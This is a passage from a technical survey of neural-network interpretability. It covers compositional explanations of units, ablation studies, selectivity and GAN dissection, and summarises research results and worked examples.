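Mu and Andreas's network was a BiLSTM, which reads each sentence in a pair forwards and backwards and summarises it in 512 numbers. It combines the two sentences' summaries with their products and differences to make 2,048 numbers. These pass through two layers of 1,024 units each, and a final step scores the three possible answers. The network was trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has 570,000 sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas analysed the second of the two layers.

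A unit in this layer has one value for each sentence pair, so sentence pairs take the place of pixels. The probe dataset was 10,000 pairs from the corpus's validation set, and the concepts were simple facts about the words:

- whether the premise contains a given word, for the 2,000 most common words, or a given part of speech, such as an adjective
- whether the hypothesis does
- whether the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words, measured by the IoU of their word lists

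Besides AND, OR and NOT, formulas could use a NEIGHBORS operator, which stands for the five words closest in meaning to a given word. Mu and Andreas counted a unit as active when its value was above zero and left out units active on fewer than 500 pairs.

Many of the formulas describe crude shortcuts. The table summarises six formulas of up to five concepts, and shows the answer that each unit's weights in the final step favour most.

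| Unit | When the formula is true | IoU | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | Mainly when "man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis | 0.12 | contradiction |
| 99 | Mainly when the sentences share over 75% of their words and the hypothesis has no adjective | 0.12 | entailment |
| 133 | The hypothesis has a word close to "couch", or a word such as "indoors" or "home" | 0.20 | contradiction |
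| 15 | Mainly when "sitting", "sleeping" or "eating" is in the hypothesis | 0.24 | contradiction |
| 39 | "Nobody" is in the hypothesis, and the premise lacks certain words | 0.47 | contradiction |
| 473 | The premise has a noun, and the hypothesis lacks "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" | 0.59 | entailment |

Such shortcuts work on this corpus because of how its sentences are worded. For example, "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction, so a network can often guess the answer without comparing the sentences. Word overlap is also unreliable outside the corpus. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) give the example of "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor" despite the shared words. On a test set of such misleading pairs, the language model BERT was right only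 17% of the time.

Unit 473 has the highest IoU in the table, yet Mu and Andreas say its formula doesn't explain it well. Most premises contain a noun, so the formula is true for a large share of the pairs. An IoU of 0.59 also means the unit is active on at least 59% of the pairs where the formula is true. When a unit is active this often, almost any formula that is usually true will overlap with it.

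### Do units with good formulas go with correct answers?

Mu and Andreas measured each network's accuracy on the inputs that activated a given unit, then correlated this accuracy with the unit's IoU. In the image network, the correlation was 0.31 with formulas of up to ten concepts, so the network tended to be more accurate when the active unit's formula fit it well. In the language network, the correlation was −0.60 with formulas of up to three concepts, so accuracy tended to be lower when the formula fit well.

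The proposed explanation is that the concepts play different roles in scene classification and entailment. Recognising objects is a sensible way to classify scenes. But entailment is too complicated for simple rules about which words appear, so a unit that follows such a rule probably relies on a shortcut. A formula that fits a unit well therefore doesn't show that the unit helps the network, because that depends on what the formula describes.

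However, the correlations don't measure how much the units contribute. A bullring unit is active on pictures of bullrings, and the network may recognise those easily with or without that unit. Similarly, Madsen and colleagues say that Mu and Andreas did not validate their explanations, and that a unit's effect on the output remains unclear because the method relates the unit only to the input.

### Copy-paste examples

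An experiment by Mu and Andreas partly answers this criticism. In both networks, the units they explained feed directly into the final scores, so the weight between a unit and an answer shows how much the unit raises that answer's score. They looked for units with a large weight for some answer but a suspicious element in the formula, then edited an input to match or break the formula. They call the edited inputs "copy-paste" adversarial examples because most involve pasting part of one picture into another.

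| Edit | Change in the prediction | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the water blue | swimming hole to grotto | Worked in many of the networks tested |
| Paste an igloo into a corridor | corridor to clean room | Quite reliable across sizes and positions, but not across networks |
| Paste a cradle into a street | street to fire escape | Less reliable across sizes and positions |
| Paste washing machines into a forest path | forest path to viaduct | Sometimes gave other scenes, such as aqueduct |

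Mu and Andreas tried their examples on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 as well as the ResNet-18 they had analysed. The swimming-hole edit, which targeted the unit for water that isn't blue, also worked in other networks, so they suspect a bias in the shared training photographs. The igloo's effect is probably a quirk of one network. Pasted objects had no effect if they were too small.

The same kind of attack worked on the language network. The network correctly inferred "The ladies are cooking" from the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became neutral, but the network answered "contradiction", as expected from unit 39. Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis caused the same mistake.

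Mu and Andreas constructed these examples by hand and give no overall success rate, so the examples show that a formula can help someone find a weakness, but not how often it will. An edit to the input also affects many units at once, so a changed prediction doesn't prove that the targeted unit caused the change. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

### Weighing fit against length

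A higher maximum length can't lower the best attainable IoU, because all the shorter formulas are still available. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore not in itself evidence that units respond to combinations of concepts. Some of the added concepts may only fit chance features of the probe images, since the search chooses and scores formulas on the same images. For unit 106, the first two additions raise the IoU from 0.049 to 0.121, while the next seven raise it only to 0.169. Another unit's IoU rises only from 0.053 for "fireplace" to 0.060 with a maximum length of ten.

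Mu and Andreas also report that units rarely share long formulas. In the image network, only 42% of length-1 labels belong to a single unit (fifteen units share "pool table"), compared with 97% of length-3 formulas. They see this as a sign that units are more specialised than network dissection suggests. But with billions of possible formulas, even two units that differ only slightly are likely to get different ones.

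Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed a measure that doesn't automatically reward length. Detection accuracy is the share of images containing a concept, or satisfying a formula, in which the unit is active on at least part of the matching region:

$$\text{DetAcc} = \frac{\text{images where the unit's active pixels overlap the formula's mask}}{\text{images where the formula's mask is not empty}}$$

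They compared the single label and the length-3 formula for each unit in four scene classifiers. The table shows the percentage of units for which the formula scored higher.

| Network | Formula better by IoU | Formula better by detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 43.2% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 42.8% |

Detection accuracy has the opposite weakness. It doesn't count activity outside the concept, so it can favour labels that are too narrow, such as "dog" for the invented pet unit in the first section. Suppose a unit is active on the bullring in 18 of 20 bullring pictures (0.90) and on the pitch in 60 of 100 pitch pictures (0.60). If no picture shows both, "bullring OR pitch" scores 78/120, or 0.65. "Bullring" alone scores higher, although the unit also responds to pitches.

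Makinwa and colleagues found that detection accuracy worked poorly for choosing formulas. When they used it to pick among the candidates with the highest IoU, 438 of the 512 ResNet-18 units ended up with a single concept, and the scores were less closely related to the network's accuracy than before. They had more success when they still ranked formulas by IoU but stopped the search once another concept no longer improved detection accuracy. This left 245 units with a single concept. By their inspection, that concept summed up what the longer formula described in 179 of these cases, while in the other 66 the longer formulas had not improved the score.

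### How often beam search misses the best formula

For years, nobody knew how close beam search came to finding the formula with the highest IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, introduced a search that is guaranteed to find that formula. Their algorithm bounds the IoU that a partial formula could reach if extended. It can then discard the formula and all its extensions if none can exceed the IoU that another formula is sure to reach.

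Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels and a partial formula shares 30 of them. Adding more concepts with AND or AND NOT can only remove pixels from the formula's mask, so the overlap can't exceed 30 pixels. The union always includes the unit's 400 pixels, so the IoU of these longer formulas can't exceed 30/400, or 0.075. If the search has already found a formula with an IoU of 0.10, it can skip them all. OR needs a looser limit because it can add shared pixels.

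La Rosa and Gilpin used formulas of up to three concepts and compared their results with those of a beam search that kept five formulas per round. With Broden's overlapping labels, beam search returned a different formula for a substantial minority of units.

| Network | Units with a different formula | Average IoU for these units, beam search | Average IoU for these units, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
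| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains in IoU are small, but the formula's meaning can change. For one unit, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", had an IoU of 0.040 and covers sinks of any colour. As in the worked example, beam search had committed too early to one way of joining two concepts.

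In about a quarter of the DenseNet cases, beam search and the optimal search returned formulas with the same IoU but different wording. One formula from beam search was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". It suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the probe dataset has no such pictures. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms.

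The new search took about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit, roughly the same as ordinary beam search on the same dataset. It is much slower for units that match no concept well. The guarantee covers only formulas that add one new concept at a time, which excludes forms such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". It also applies only to IoU, so the search can still replace "red" with a list of red places.

### Formulas for weak activations

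All the image formulas so far describe a unit's strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method to weaker ones. They used K-means clustering to sort each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula of length 3 for each range. They also developed a way to estimate a formula's IoU before calculating it, which cut the search from over an hour per unit to less than two minutes.

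The units studied were in the last layer of a ResNet-18. A formula counts as unspecialised if it consists of very common concepts that recur across units. One example is "black OR blue OR grey".

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Unspecialised formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas with the highest IoU are therefore the least informative. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula in every activation range of untrained networks and concluded that the search returns such formulas by default when activations are random. This is probably because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas, so they overlap a lot even if unrelated.

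From the third range up, the formulas describe more specific things. Unit 455, for example, matches streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues also noticed that weaker activations often surround the object that the strongest ones cover. This may be partly because interpolating the activation maps puts a ring of intermediate values around every peak.

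La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by eye, as Mu and Andreas had done, and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range of activation. Unit 368, for example, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The share is higher than Mu and Andreas's 31% partly because the test was stricter. A unit passed only if its formulas for all the ranges were related. La Rosa and colleagues describe their judgements as subjective and the figures as only indicative. But the result agrees with the weighted sums in the previous section, where a snowmobile and ski unit also responded weakly to dog-like animals.

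### What NOT means

The long formula for unit 106 includes "AND NOT football field" because leaving out the football-field pixels raised the IoU. This doesn't show that football fields suppress the unit. The unit may be inactive on them because something in them lowers its activation, or because they contain nothing that raises it.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied units suppressed in this way. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. A network can form such a unit with one positive and one negative weight. Suppose a unit adds the output of a fur unit and subtracts the output of a unit for another breed's snout. If the fur unit outputs 5 and the snout unit outputs 0, the result is 5. If the snout then appears and its unit's output rises to 4, the result falls to 1.

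To look for this effect in networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the unit's average activation again.

| Pasted patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
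| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| The kind that activates the unit most | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| The kind that activates the unit least | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches reduced activation far more than random ones did, especially in the two convolutional networks. Some reduction was likely because the researchers chose these patches for their low activation, but the patches weren't guaranteed to have the same effect on other images that strongly activated the unit.

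They also tested concepts that followed a NOT in formulas found with Mu and Andreas's method. For the VGG-19 units that had such a concept, the average activation was 2.51 with a patch showing it and 2.53 with a random patch. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. A NOT in a formula is therefore poor evidence that the concept suppresses the unit. The formulas can still be right, because they describe which pixels a unit is active on, not how the unit responds when a new object appears in a corner.

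The concepts that did suppress a unit often came from a class similar to the one the unit supported. For example, features of one dog breed, the Leonberger, suppressed a ResNet-50 unit that was important for recognising another, the Border Collie. Hesse and colleagues show three such cases and say they saw the pattern across several units, but they did not measure how common it is.

A network's final output can also depend on something being absent. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which a colourful patch appeared beside every benign lesion and no malignant one. A standard correction penalised the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When the researchers added patches to malignant lesions instead, the network recognised only 17% of those lesions, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.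 Penalising the network for that as well raised the figure to 43%.

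## Removing units from image classifiers

A label describes when a unit is active, but that activity affects the network's output only through the weights in later layers. Suppose a scene classifier calculates the "ski resort" score of a photograph from three units. Their values, multiplied by their weights, add up to 13. The "beach" score, which doesn't depend on these units, is 9, so the network outputs "ski resort".

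| Unit | Value | Weight for "ski resort" | Score without the unit | Answer without the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 5 | 2 | 3 | beach |
| mountain | 3 | 1 | 10 | ski resort |
| tree | 8 | 0 | 13 | ski resort |

The tree unit has no effect on this score, however well it matches trees. The mountain unit does have an effect, but a test that only counts correct answers would not detect it here.

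Researchers use ablation to test whether a network relies on a unit. They force the unit to output zero, leave the rest of the network alone, and measure how much worse it performs. Editing the picture tests whether the unit responds to the concept it is labeled with. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove the volcano from a photograph, the activation of a ResNet-50 unit associated with volcanoes fell to nearly zero. That supports the label but doesn't show whether the network uses the unit.

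### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation on any class, and μ_-max is its average activation on all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

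They ablated units one at a time in a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured a unit's importance by how much removing it changed the network's loss on the test images. In the digit network, importance hardly correlated with selectivity (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

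Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, but they acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as wheels or snow. The two can differ a lot. For example, four of CIFAR-10's ten classes are vehicles, so a perfect vehicle detector that responded equally to all four would have a class selectivity of only 0.5.

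### Damage to single classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of the damage from removing units. It tested AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet or on 365 kinds of scene from Places, and measured the change in accuracy for each class separately.

One unit in the conv5 layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Because the 365 classes are equally common, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy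 by as much as 1 point.

The largest of 365 changes will usually look impressive, even if they are all noise. To control for this, the study also rotated the layer at random, as in the rotation experiments described earlier, and removed the rotated directions one at a time. Each direction had the same 365 chances to produce a large loss, but the largest losses were smaller than those from removing real units.

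In the scene-trained AlexNet, as in the other study, removing a more class-selective unit reduced overall accuracy less. But it reduced accuracy more on the class that the removal affected most. A unit's concept IoU also predicted this largest loss, though less well than class selectivity did, perhaps because a unit for a common object spreads its contribution over many classes.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a digit network with only 30 hidden units and found one unit that mattered mainly for a single digit and another that mattered for several. Removing the first lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly by damaging recognition of the digit 1. Removing the second lowered it by 44.5 points, with losses of over 80 points on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9. The first unit is easier to interpret, although it matters less overall. Average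 accuracy can also hide gains on individual digits. Removing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

The effect of removing selective units also depends on the layer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed units from ResNet-50 in order of selectivity. This did less damage than removing units in random order in the early and intermediate layers, but more in the last group of layers, as expected so close to the final decision.

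### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues applied the class-by-class test to the VGG-16 scene classifier whose units they had labelled. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, one at a time and without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from all other scenes. The four units whose removal did the most damage were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, which are all things one would expect to see at a ski resort.

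They then removed whole groups of units. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removal on held-out images, to avoid choosing units that happened to matter for particular test images.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
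| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns report accuracy on different tasks. The ski-resort column gives balanced accuracy, as in the earlier test of the airplane unit. If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises only about 7% without the 20 units.

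Removing the units must also have lowered accuracy on classes other than ski resorts, because overall accuracy across the 365 classes fell by 0.7 points, and complete failure on one class could account for at most 0.27 points. The average loss among the other classes was small.

The pattern holds for the other scenes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each of the 365 classes in turn, single-class accuracy fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units lowered it by an average of only 3.6%. The network therefore relies on a small group of units for each class, and these groups overlap. The top four units for every class add up to 1,460 selections from only 512 units, so the average unit is among the top four for nearly three classes.

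Units that ranked among the four most important for more classes also tended to have a higher IoU with their concept. One explanation is that a concept such as "tree" is useful in many scenes, so training produces a unit that detects it accurately. But trees are also common and large in scene photographs, which could raise both the IoU of a tree unit and the number of classes it affects.

### Units under adversarial attack

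An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image's pixels so that a network misclassifies it, although a person sees no difference. Bau and colleagues used a standard attack to make the classifier label a ski-resort photograph "bedroom", then compared the units' activations before and after. The peak activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell. Units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active where the photograph showed none of these things.

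Across 1,000 attacked images with various target classes, the units whose peak activation changed most were those that ablation had identified as most important to the original or target class. This is partly expected, because an attack succeeds by changing the final scores, and the important units are by definition the ones that affect those scores most. The labels help describe the error in words, as later layers receiving signals for a bed and a sofa instead of snow and a mountain. They don't explain why such small pixel changes can produce those signals.

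### Choosing units by label

Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked at the labels afterwards. The ski-resort experiment shows that a few units matter greatly to each class and that the top four have plausible labels, but not that labelled units matter more than unlabelled ones. Many other labels would also have seemed plausible, since ski resorts contain people, sky and buildings as well as snow. A stricter test would choose units by their labels and predict which classes the network will recognize less accurately without them.

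*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units* tested whether a unit's matching scores can predict which class its removal would damage most. It used the conv5 units of five AlexNets trained on the same scenes from different random initial weights. A simple classifier, whose only input was a unit's IoU with every concept in Broden, learned from the units of three networks. On the units of the other two, it predicted the right class out of 365 in 38.7% of cases. Matching scores therefore carry information about what a unit does, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

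More recent studies have switched off components chosen for their function in newer kinds of network. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose units are arranged on a sheet, with units that respond to similar things clustered together. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition, while suppressing the regions for bodies, scenes or objects did not. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between image patches. Switching off the 4.5% to 10.1% of heads chosen for their role in reading made five versions of CLIP harder to mislead with text placed in a picture. As expected, it also made them worse at recognising printed words.

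*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports a larger contrast for groups of connected nodes that together represent a concept. Removing these groups from transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random nodes. This comparison is lenient because many of the random nodes may be inactive on the relevant images. None of these three studies selected components by their overlap with concept masks, so they support the general idea of labelling by function more than network dissection's own labels.

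A unit's high activity can also be misleading, because the unit may lower the score of the network's top class. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculate how much each unit raises or lowers that score. A simple version multiplies the unit's activation by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. A unit with a high activation of 10 and a rate of −0.3 contributes −3 to the score.

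They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of ResNet-50 units that tend to contribute together. Removing 2% of the units in a layer, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the spider class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only selected units gave a network that could recognise black widows and little else, much like the ski-resort result. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions identified the necessary units more reliably than groups based on activations, which is a problem for methods that, like dissection, use only activations.

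### What setting a unit to zero does

Ablation is meant to remove the information a unit carries, but it also gives the later layers an input they may never have received in training. Some of the damage could come from this unusual input.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) shows how much setting a component to zero can overstate a network's dependence on its contents. The paper studies registers, extra tokens that some vision transformers use alongside the image patches to hold information about the whole picture. Setting the registers of a small DINOv3 model to zero after each block lowered its classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them instead with average values, random noise with a similar spread, or the registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0% or 62.1%. Accuracy therefore depended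 on the registers holding plausible values, but not the values for that particular image. However, replacing the token that summarises the image with its average value was as harmful as setting it to zero.

Zero is a more natural value for a removed unit in the convolutional classifiers, because after ReLU a snow unit already outputs zero on many pictures without snow. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units of their CIFAR-10 networks at their average activation hurt performance more than fixing them at zero. This makes sense, since a snow unit fixed at its average would signal a little snow in every picture.

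With 492 of its 512 units set to zero, a layer produces output unlike anything the VGG-16 classifier processed in training, which may partly explain why the classifier's accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. This also makes the 77.7% accuracy on ski resorts with only 20 units remaining more impressive.

### Redundant units

If two units both detect snow and either is enough, removing just one has no effect, so testing units one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Meyes and colleagues looked for such cases in their digit network by removing pairs of units. Removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s only when both units were removed.

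Removing groups of units reduces this problem. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units* repeatedly removed the remaining unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. The procedure can still miss a pair of interchangeable units, since removing either one alone barely changes accuracy. The network is unlikely to have such redundancy for ski resorts, though. If the other 492 units could recognize them alone, accuracy would not have fallen to 53.5% without the top 20.

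A network can also learn to do without units that it currently needs. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from either of two important layers of a VGG-19 and retrained the rest. One pass through the training data brought top-five accuracy back to within 1 percentage point of the original. Even with about 80% of a layer's filters removed, repeated retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 points. Ablation therefore shows what a particular trained network depends on but is weak evidence of what the task requires.

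*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives conditions for trusting such experiments in transformers. The intervention must remove only the intended component, the measure must have room to fall, and the effect must exceed that of matched controls on data not used to choose the component. The ski-resort experiment used separate data, as required, but its measure, at 53.5%, has almost no room left to fall.

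### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network had to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They added the average selectivity of all units to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

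A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The table shows what happened when they penalised it.

| Network | Training images | Reduction in selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | about 2.5-fold | no change |
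| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | fell by about 2 points |
| Similar to VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested. With the strongest reward, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether selectivity had only moved from single units to combinations of units, which the penalty didn't apply to. They searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these sums also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved to combinations. In the last two, the best sums stayed about as selective as before. Network dissection finds most of its object detectors in those two layers.

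These results show that a network can classify well with few class-selective units, but not that it can do so without concept detectors. A wheel unit that responds to cars, buses and bicycles already has fairly low class selectivity, so the penalty might have little effect on it. Dissecting the penalised networks would show whether they still contain concept detectors.

Ranadive and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, but varied when it began. Without a penalty, selectivity rose sharply in the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next few passes in the early and intermediate layers. Penalising selectivity from the start made the trained network significantly less accurate, but a penalty that began after five passes made little difference. Removing selective units from the early and intermediate layers was generally more harmful early in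 training than later, although removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones throughout training. They suggest that selective units serve as crude shortcuts while the network still behaves almost linearly, and that those in the finished network's earlier layers are mostly left over from that phase.

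## Switching units off and on in image generators

Researchers can see what a unit in an image generator contributes by removing it and looking at how the picture changes. In a classifier, they would see only a change in the scores. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used this method to test whether units that match trees or doors also make trees and doors appear.

### A unit comes before the picture

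A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give the original objective, in which x is a real photograph:

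$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this total by giving high probabilities to photographs and low ones to generated images. It adjusts the generator to lower the total by producing images that the discriminator can't tell from photographs. The photographs have no labels, so any generator unit that matches trees developed without information about which pixels show a tree.

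Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, whose training starts with small images and adds layers for finer detail. Each generator had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms or church exteriors. The generator is shaped roughly like a classifier in reverse, with activation maps that grow from 4 by 4 positions in the first layers to 256 by 256 in the last. Most of the experiments used the fourth layer, layer4, which has 512 units with 8-by-8 maps, so each position corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square in the finished image.

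In a classifier, the picture comes first, and a lamp unit is active because the picture contains a lamp. In a generator, the units are active before there is a picture. Unit 381 in a kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 is active where a lampshade will appear, so it can't be detecting the lampshade. It may help to draw it, or it may just be active at the same time as other units that do.

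The first part of the generator computes all the activations of one layer, r = h(z), and the rest computes the image from them, x = f(r). The layer must therefore contain all the information about every tree in the picture. The experiments test whether a small group of units carries this information separately from the layer's other units.

### Matching units to generated images

GAN dissection has two phases. The first, also called dissection, labels units by IoU, as in a classifier. But here the masks come from running the segmentation model described earlier on the generated images.

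The activation threshold, t, differs from the one for classifiers. Instead of making every unit active at 0.5% of positions, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold for each pair of unit and concept by maximising the information quality ratio:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

Here r_u^↑ is the stretched activation map of unit u, and s_c(x) is the mask for concept c. H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about whether the unit is active at a pixel and whether the pixel shows the concept. I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one of these facts reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio is 0 if the facts are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

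Suppose tables fill half of all pixels. At a threshold of 3, a unit is active on exactly the table pixels, so H and I are both 1 bit and the ratio is 1. At a threshold of 8, it is active on only half of the table pixels. H is then 1.5 bits, I is 0.31 bits and the ratio is 0.21, so the method picks 3. Bau and colleagues used different images for choosing thresholds and for scoring.

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. This score used a threshold fitted to each concept, which makes high scores easier to reach, so it isn't comparable with the scores of classifier units. In 2020, Bau and colleagues went back to a single threshold for each unit.

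Units that match objects are most common in a generator's middle layers. In the first layer of a living-room generator, almost no units matched objects, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while those from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. The 2020 study found a similar peak at layer5 of a kitchen generator, where 19 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material. In the VGG-16 classifier, the number of objects peaked in the last convolutional layer. This difference makes sense because a classifier's last layers lead to a category, while a generator's lead to pixels.

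The units' labels also matched the type of scene each generator produced. The kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies.

Better generators had more matching units. Bau and colleagues compared a basic Progressive GAN with two improved versions. When the discriminator was given statistics about a whole batch of images, the generator's units matched over 40% more distinct objects, parts and materials. A further change, normalising the activations at each position, raised the number of matching units by 19%. This is only one series of three models, and the earlier AlexNet experiments showed that a change can raise accuracy while reducing the number of detectors.

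### Forcing units off and on

Dissection can show only that a unit and an object tend to occur together. In the second phase, called intervention, Bau and colleagues changed the activations of a set of units, U, at a set of positions, P, and left everything else in the layer as it was:

$$x = f(r_{U,P},\, r_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad x_a = f(0,\, r_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad x_i = f(k,\, r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

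The first formula gives the original image, the second the image after ablation, and the third the image after insertion. The constant k holds each unit's average activation at places where the object appears.

The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference between how much of the object appears with the units on and how much appears with them off:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

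Suppose a researcher tests a set of tree units on three images. The invented figures below are the shares of pixels that the segmentation model marks as tree.

| Image | Unchanged | Units off | Units on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The ACE is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34. To make rare and common objects comparable, Bau and colleagues divide by the object's average share in the unchanged images, which gives 0.34/0.20 = 1.7. The second image has no trees to remove, so only insertion can show an effect there. For ablation alone, they report the share of the object's pixels that disappears, which is (0.20 − 0.06)/0.20 = 70% here.

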